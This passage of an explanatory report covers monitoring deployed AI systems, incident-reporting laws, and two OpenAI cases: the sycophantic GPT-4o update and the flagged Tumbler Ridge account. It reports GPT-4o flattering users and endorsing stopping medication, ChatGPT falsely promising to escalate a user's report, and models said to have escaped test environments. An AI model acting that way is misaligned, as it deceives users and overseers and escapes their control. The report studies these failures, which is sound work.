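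The corruption in that test never ended, so the result may not contradict the warning about retraining on corrupted data. A model fitted to faulty records kept receiving faulty records, so the test did not cover the lender's problem, in which someone later repairs the feed. On a stream where the corruption was temporary and a real change followed, the program beat retraining on every flag by about 200 points out of 31,000 and lost to retraining at fixed intervals by about 390. With a different type of model, retraining on every flag beat the program. The experiment therefore provides little evidence either way about the lender's case.

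The program avoided unnecessary retraining. On the five streams with artificial faults, before the fault began, it retrained an eighth to a third as often as the policy that retrained on every flag. That could matter to a bank where each new model needs validation, although the program scored lower than that policy on four of the five streams.

Its biggest practical weakness is delay. The program waits for labels three times, once to train the new model and once in each of the two canary stages. A lender that waits a year to learn who defaulted would need more than three years to finish one cycle. If it used missed first payments as labels instead, which take 45 days to arrive, it would still need at least four and a half months. The best settings also varied. Ten of 21 changes to the settings helped on one group of streams and hurt on another, so a team should replay its own past data before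 copying any of the values.

Sadeghian and colleagues wrote down their predictions beforehand and report that most failed, which makes the results easier to trust. They also warn that automatic rollback in fields such as credit and healthcare can silently restore a model whose known faults prompted the retraining. They advise keeping a person in the decision for such uses.

### Legal deadlines that an alert can start

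Some alerts also start a legal clock. Sidhu and colleagues compare the definitions in three laws:

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems | Developers of the most advanced models | Developers of the most advanced models |
| What is reportable | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights, or from loss of control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, if this shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Same definition as California |
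| Deadline | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| In force | Unclear, but hard to enforce before December 2027 | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. In California, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The EU definition covers only harm that has occurred, so the lender would have had nothing to report if its engineer had caught the wrong incomes before the model refused anyone.

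The two state laws put the duty on whoever develops the model, so a company that builds a chatbot on another firm's model would normally have no deadline under either. A general chatbot is also not on the EU's list of high-risk uses, so dangerous medication advice might not trigger any of these deadlines, even if it injured someone. Hiring software is on the list, and if it discriminated unlawfully, that could count as a breach of fundamental rights and give the supplier 15 days to report. The employer would first have to tell the supplier, so the monthly check of selection rates could lead to a legal deadline.

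Article 73 is in the same chapter of the Act as Article 72, so its starting date is uncertain for the same reason. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal*, written before legislators adopted the postponement, listed incident reporting among the duties to be delayed.

Some reports will go to the EU's AI Office instead of a national authority. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Office is now the sole supervisor of systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI in very large online platforms and search engines. It will receive serious incident reports as part of that role.

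An earlier version of New York's law defined reportable incidents as those causing at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The legislature then adopted California's definition but kept a reporting deadline shorter than California's 15 days (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that a "large" developer is one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, as in California. It also reports that penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

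The laws also differ in when their time limits begin. In the EU, the limits run from when the company becomes aware of the incident, and in California from when the company discovers it. In New York, the 72 hours run from when the company determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, according to the governor's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A company could gain time by investigating slowly before making that determination. Regulators could check for this if the incident record shows when staff first suspected the problem.

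An investigation is often still under way when a report is due, so the first report has to be simple. According to IRMI, New York requires the date, why the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. The European Commission's template includes the likely cause and leaves the definite one to a final report.

Under Article 73, a provider that has not yet informed the authorities also must not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A runbook for level 1 incidents should therefore have the engineer save the evidence and call the legal contact before anyone experiments with the system.

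### How well the chain works

There is little evidence that the full monitoring process, from alert to repair, reduces harm. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, 78 sources present an approach or tool, and 45 of them give no formal evaluation. Another 24 report tests on stored data or in controlled settings, and nine report an evaluation in live production. Most of the 45 are vendors' websites. For example, one vendor claims that its product resolves incidents 20% to 30% faster but reports no evaluation to support the figure. The evidence is thinnest for generative AI, where 33 of the 50 sources are tool websites.

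Existing evaluations mostly measure whether a monitor detects known faults and how fast it runs. Few measure whether it helps engineers make better decisions or reduces harm to users. A monitor could detect every fault in these tests and still be of little use if nobody knew how to respond to its alerts.

Response is the least developed stage. The review found only two established techniques, guardrails and automatic retraining. Both usually carry out a fixed action without first establishing the cause. A person still has to interpret any failure that doesn't fit the fixed action and intervene. Automatic retraining is probably worse to leave unsupervised, because someone can switch off a mistaken filter in minutes, while a badly retrained model may seem like an improvement for months.

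The 2025 survey gives some idea of how long people take. Naveed and colleagues asked practitioners in 11 countries how long they needed to identify and fix a problem in a deployed system:

| Time to identify and fix | Share of practitioners |
|---|---|
| Less than a day | 16% |
| 1 to 2 days | 44% |
| 3 to 5 days | 23% |
| A week | 4% |
| More than a week | 12% |

For about 40% of them, the work usually takes at least three days. A developer with similar delays would often have to send its report to New York before finishing the repair.

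These figures are rough because the 91 respondents relied on memory, and the question combined detection with repair and serious problems with trivial ones. The researchers recruited most respondents through social media and direct messages, and the other 28 through a paid panel. About a third lived in Pakistan, and two-thirds worked in teams of ten or fewer, so the results may not apply to large banks or AI developers.

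The survey also can't show whether monitoring prevents problems. About three-quarters of the practitioners who monitored their systems had run into problems after deployment, compared with about half of those who didn't. Monitoring probably didn't cause the extra problems, since people who don't look for faults find fewer of them, and teams may be more likely to monitor systems that have already failed.

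In their review, Naveed and colleagues propose testing the whole chain by deliberately introducing faults. The team would measure how long it takes to find the cause, whether the repair works, whether the fault comes back and whether the response breaks anything else. They also propose automating responses in steps. Software would first recommend an action, then carry it out with a person's approval, and act alone only after its choices had proved correct. Nobody has yet shown that this gradual approach produces better results, but it would create a record of how often the software was right.

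The lender could run such a test without waiting for researchers. Once a quarter, someone would take a day's applications, divide the incomes by 12, and run them through a copy of the system so that no real applicant was affected. They would time each step until the engineer on call put the refusals on hold. Running the drill at two in the morning would also test whether the phone numbers in the runbook still work.

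## Two OpenAI cases: the GPT-4o update and the Tumbler Ridge account

In two cases at OpenAI, staff noticed a warning sign and the company made a decision it later changed its mind about. In April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, although some of its testers had doubts. In June 2025, it banned a ChatGPT user whom its systems had flagged for possible violence, but did not tell the police. Eight months later, that user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

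### The checks before the April 2025 update

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that staff test many small changes to the training separately, then combine them in one model and evaluate it. During training, the model writes replies, a set of *reward signals* scores them, and high-scoring replies become more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

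The combined model then went through four kinds of check:

| Check | What it covers | Result in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, on stored test sets | Generally good |
| Expert testing | How the model feels in conversation | Some testers found it slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Did not block the launch |
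| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users who get the new version | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they weren't designed to detect sycophancy. OpenAI used its tests for other misbehaviour, such as deception, more to track progress than to block launches. It also hadn't explicitly asked the expert testers to look for sycophancy.

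OpenAI's A/B test measured the model partly by users' thumbs-up ratings, which were also the new reward signal in its training. If users give flattering answers a thumbs-up, a model trained this way will flatter them more and also do better in the test.

### Sycophancy had no threshold to cross

No evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet added their work to the process. Without a metric, OpenAI had no baseline or threshold for sycophancy, and so no score that could have stopped the launch. Only testers raised doubts, which managers weighed against good test results and satisfied users. They launched the update, a decision OpenAI now describes as "the wrong call".

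OpenAI could have had a metric for sycophancy, since Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) points to two public collections of tests for it. A simple test asks the model 1,000 factual questions twice, once as a user who leans towards the right answer and once as a user who leans towards a wrong one. If the old version changes its answer on 80 questions and the new one on 140, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Such a test might still have missed much of what went wrong in April, because the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, none of which depends on a question of fact.

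The decision was harder at the time than it looks now. Testers will probably dislike something about most new versions, and this time some of them were more concerned about tone and style. A company that cancelled every update on such grounds would release very little. The testers' vague doubts may not have justified cancelling the release, but they did justify another test. Managers could have delayed the launch by a few days, asked the testers for examples, and had people compare a few hundred pairs of replies from the old and new versions.

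### The rollback and what OpenAI promised

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. Staff watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Users reported, for example, that it had endorsed a decision to stop taking medication. Late that night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

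Monitoring after release therefore worked much better than the checks before it, but a release to far fewer people would probably have produced the same complaints. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so if OpenAI had held the release at 1% of them over the weekend, about 5 million people would have had the new version.

OpenAI announced several changes to its process:

- It would treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as grounds to block a launch. Testers' judgement could be enough, even when A/B results looked good.
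- It would add sycophancy evaluations to the release process.
- In some cases, volunteers would try a new version before its launch.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It hadn't announced this one in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

Outsiders can confirm only part of this. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. It also listed basic unanswered questions, such as who authorised the release and what result the update needed in order to pass.

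OpenAI has since widened what it measures. By October 2025, it was publishing results on emotional reliance, and it later described new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health.

Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed more than a million words of one user's conversation with ChatGPT in May 2025, soon after the rollback. ChatGPT had encouraged the user's delusions for nearly a month. Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages in the conversation. Either OpenAI wasn't running such tools on live conversations, so they triggered no alert, or it was running them and nobody acted on the flags in time. The user also tried to report the problem in the chat, and ChatGPT falsely promised to escalate the conversation inside OpenAI.

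The promise to give staff's judgement more weight is the hardest to check. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees warned executives about weak security months before OpenAI's models escaped their test environments. Executives told them that testing had to move as fast as possible to meet release dates. The dispute was about security rather than how a chatbot talks to people, but OpenAI again put releasing on time ahead of employees' warnings.

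### The Tumbler Ridge account, from flag to ban

The main primary source on the Tumbler Ridge case is O'Leary (2026), a letter of 26 February from OpenAI's vice president of global policy to Canada's AI minister. In June 2025, an automated system flagged the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the account to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it because, according to the letter, it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

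The account had to cross thresholds for human review, a ban and referral before OpenAI would report it to the police. It crossed only the first two. Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* describes the referral rule that OpenAI made public later that year, which allowed reviewers to report a user who posed an imminent threat to others.

The attack took place on 10 February 2026. On 21 February, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned the suspect's account without going to the police. Canadian ministers met the company three days later.

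By then the suspect's name was public, and OpenAI had discovered that the same person had used a second account, which its system for recognising banned users who return had missed. OpenAI gave the account to the police on finding it.

The ban had therefore failed as a safety measure too. A ban keeps someone off a service only if the company recognises them when they come back. It also stops the company from monitoring the account that produced the warning, so the company won't know if the danger grows.

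### The revised criteria

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had revised its referral criteria several months before the letter, with help from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. The new criteria do not require a user's conversation to reveal the target, means and timing of planned violence. O'Leary added that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account now. In the letter, O'Leary also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and periodic assessment of the thresholds that automated systems use to detect possible violence.

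According to Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats*, the Canadian government considered the original decision a failure and threatened to regulate chatbots if their developers couldn't show that they had proper safeguards.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, describes the current process:

1. Automated tools, including classifiers and reasoning models, flag an account or conversation.
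2. Trained staff read the flagged activity in context, including the surrounding conversation and patterns over time. They can dismiss the flag, find a violation or escalate the case.
3. If there are signs of serious real-world harm, staff investigate further and assess the risk with structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.
4. OpenAI notifies the police if the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

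The letter doesn't say whether OpenAI applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned for violence. If the criteria changed several months before late February, as O'Leary's dates indicate, they changed before the attack, and OpenAI could have rechecked those accounts. A company that lowers a threshold for a severe harm should recheck the recent cases that fell just short of the old one. If OpenAI still had the conversations, a recheck might have led to a referral in time for the police to act.

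The word "imminent" is also hard to apply to this case. The attack came eight months after the flag, so to refer the account now, reviewers would have to interpret the word loosely or give more weight to other signs of danger. O'Leary also knew about the attack when judging that the account would qualify. For a fairer test, OpenAI could mix this account with several hundred others it banned for violence in 2025 and have reviewers who don't recognise the account apply the new criteria to all of them. The number of other accounts they referred would show roughly how many more people OpenAI would report under the new threshold.

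### Lawsuits and investigations in 2026

In July, the Government of British Columbia (2026) hired lawyers to pursue OpenAI over what it called a "documented failure" to tell police about explicit threats. *Tumbler Ridge RCMP detachment updates on shooting investigation* (Hitchins, 2026) reports that the police investigation was still active that month.

The province filed its lawsuit in a federal court in San Francisco in September. Its central allegation, reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026), is that OpenAI's review team recommended a referral to the RCMP, Canada's national police, and the company's leaders refused. No court has tested this. OpenAI responded that it remained committed to working with governments and police and to continuing its safety work. The week before, it had asked the court to dismiss dozens of claims by victims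 and families, arguing that the cases belonged in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are.

The allegation affects what OpenAI needs to fix. If reviewers found that the account fell short of the criteria, the criteria were the problem, and OpenAI has changed them. If reviewers recommended a referral and executives overruled them, OpenAI would also need a rule that says who may overrule a reviewer and requires that person to give written reasons.

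British Columbia's privacy commissioner is investigating OpenAI separately. The Canadian Press (2026) reports in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* that the commissioner's office opened its investigation in June, after OpenAI did not provide information the office had requested. In September the office ordered the company to produce the information, and OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order.

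OpenAI also refused the province's request for the chat records. Mother Jones magazine published details of the chats in November, according to *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026). These details concern the months before the attack, so they may come from the second account rather than from the chats reviewers read in June 2025.

### Should the referral threshold be lower?

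The argument for a lower threshold is that police can act only on warnings they receive. British Columbia argues in its lawsuit that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy".

At least one of OpenAI's referrals has led to a guilty plea. APPSO's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes a Florida man who told ChatGPT that he planned to kill a former partner. OpenAI's automated system flagged the messages, its reviewers reported them to the FBI, and local detectives compared the chats with texts he had sent her. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation.

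Even this case contained a claim that reviewers couldn't check from the chats. According to a Korean report, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), the man had told ChatGPT he had bought guns, but his lawyer later said he owned none.

The main argument against a lower threshold is that real attackers are extremely rare, so most of the additional people reported to police would probably be harmless. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a disputed case in Brazil, where a man spent 54 days in custody after OpenAI passed information to the FBI. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that investigators received only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The replies could help show whether a user was planning something, writing fiction or following the chatbot's lead. But sending police the whole conversation would expose more of the user's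 private life.

APPSO also objects that users who fear being reported will censor themselves, so people who need help may hide the thoughts that would have shown they need it. Therapists face a similar conflict between confidentiality and the duty to protect others, which the Tarasoff case in California made famous in the 1970s. US law allows companies to disclose users' data voluntarily in an emergency but sets no specific safety standard, so OpenAI largely decides where to set the threshold.

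More referrals also require more reviewers. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with disturbing messages. If OpenAI lowered its thresholds without hiring more reviewers, the most urgent cases could wait longer for review.

The case for a lower threshold is strongest for accounts that trained reviewers have read and banned for violence, and much weaker for accounts that only a classifier has flagged. There are far fewer of these bans than automated flags, and the reviewers have already ruled out many jokes, stories and news questions.

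### How many referrals OpenAI makes

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. That is about two a day, or one for every 4.5 million weekly users if ChatGPT still had the 900 million that OpenAI reported in February.

Rijo points out that OpenAI gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the revised criteria increased referrals. OpenAI also didn't disclose which countries received the referrals or how many led to arrests. It said they were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to news reports on two cases, including the disputed one in Brazil.

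OpenAI's regular transparency reports mostly count the requests that governments send to the company. OpenAI received ten emergency requests for user data in the second half of 2025, and its *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 for the first half of 2026. The same page lists 126,597 child-safety reports for those six months, so the company can publish exact figures on what it reports to others.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026, but OpenAI hasn't committed to particular metrics. To judge the threshold, outsiders would need at least the number of accounts that staff considered for referral, the number they referred, and what the police found. They would also need to know how many people committed serious violence after OpenAI reviewed their accounts and decided not to report them. Police may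 not tell OpenAI how a case ended, so some of these figures would be incomplete.

### Where the two responses failed

The GPT-4o failure began at the define stage, because OpenAI had no metric for sycophancy. Some testers noticed something anyway, but they had no power to stop the launch. A sycophancy evaluation fixes the first problem, but the next unexpected fault will also lack a metric, so the testers' authority matters at least as much.

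In the Tumbler Ridge case, the failure came at the response stage. A more sensitive classifier would not have changed the June 2025 decision, because the account had already reached human reviewers. If British Columbia's allegation is true, managers overruled people who had examined the evidence directly, as they did in the GPT-4o case.

OpenAI also learned of its GPT-4o mistake much sooner than its Tumbler Ridge one. Millions of people used the GPT-4o update, and their complaints exposed the problem within three days. When OpenAI decides not to call the police about a user, it finds out that the decision was wrong only if the person goes on to hurt someone, which took eight months in the Tumbler Ridge case.
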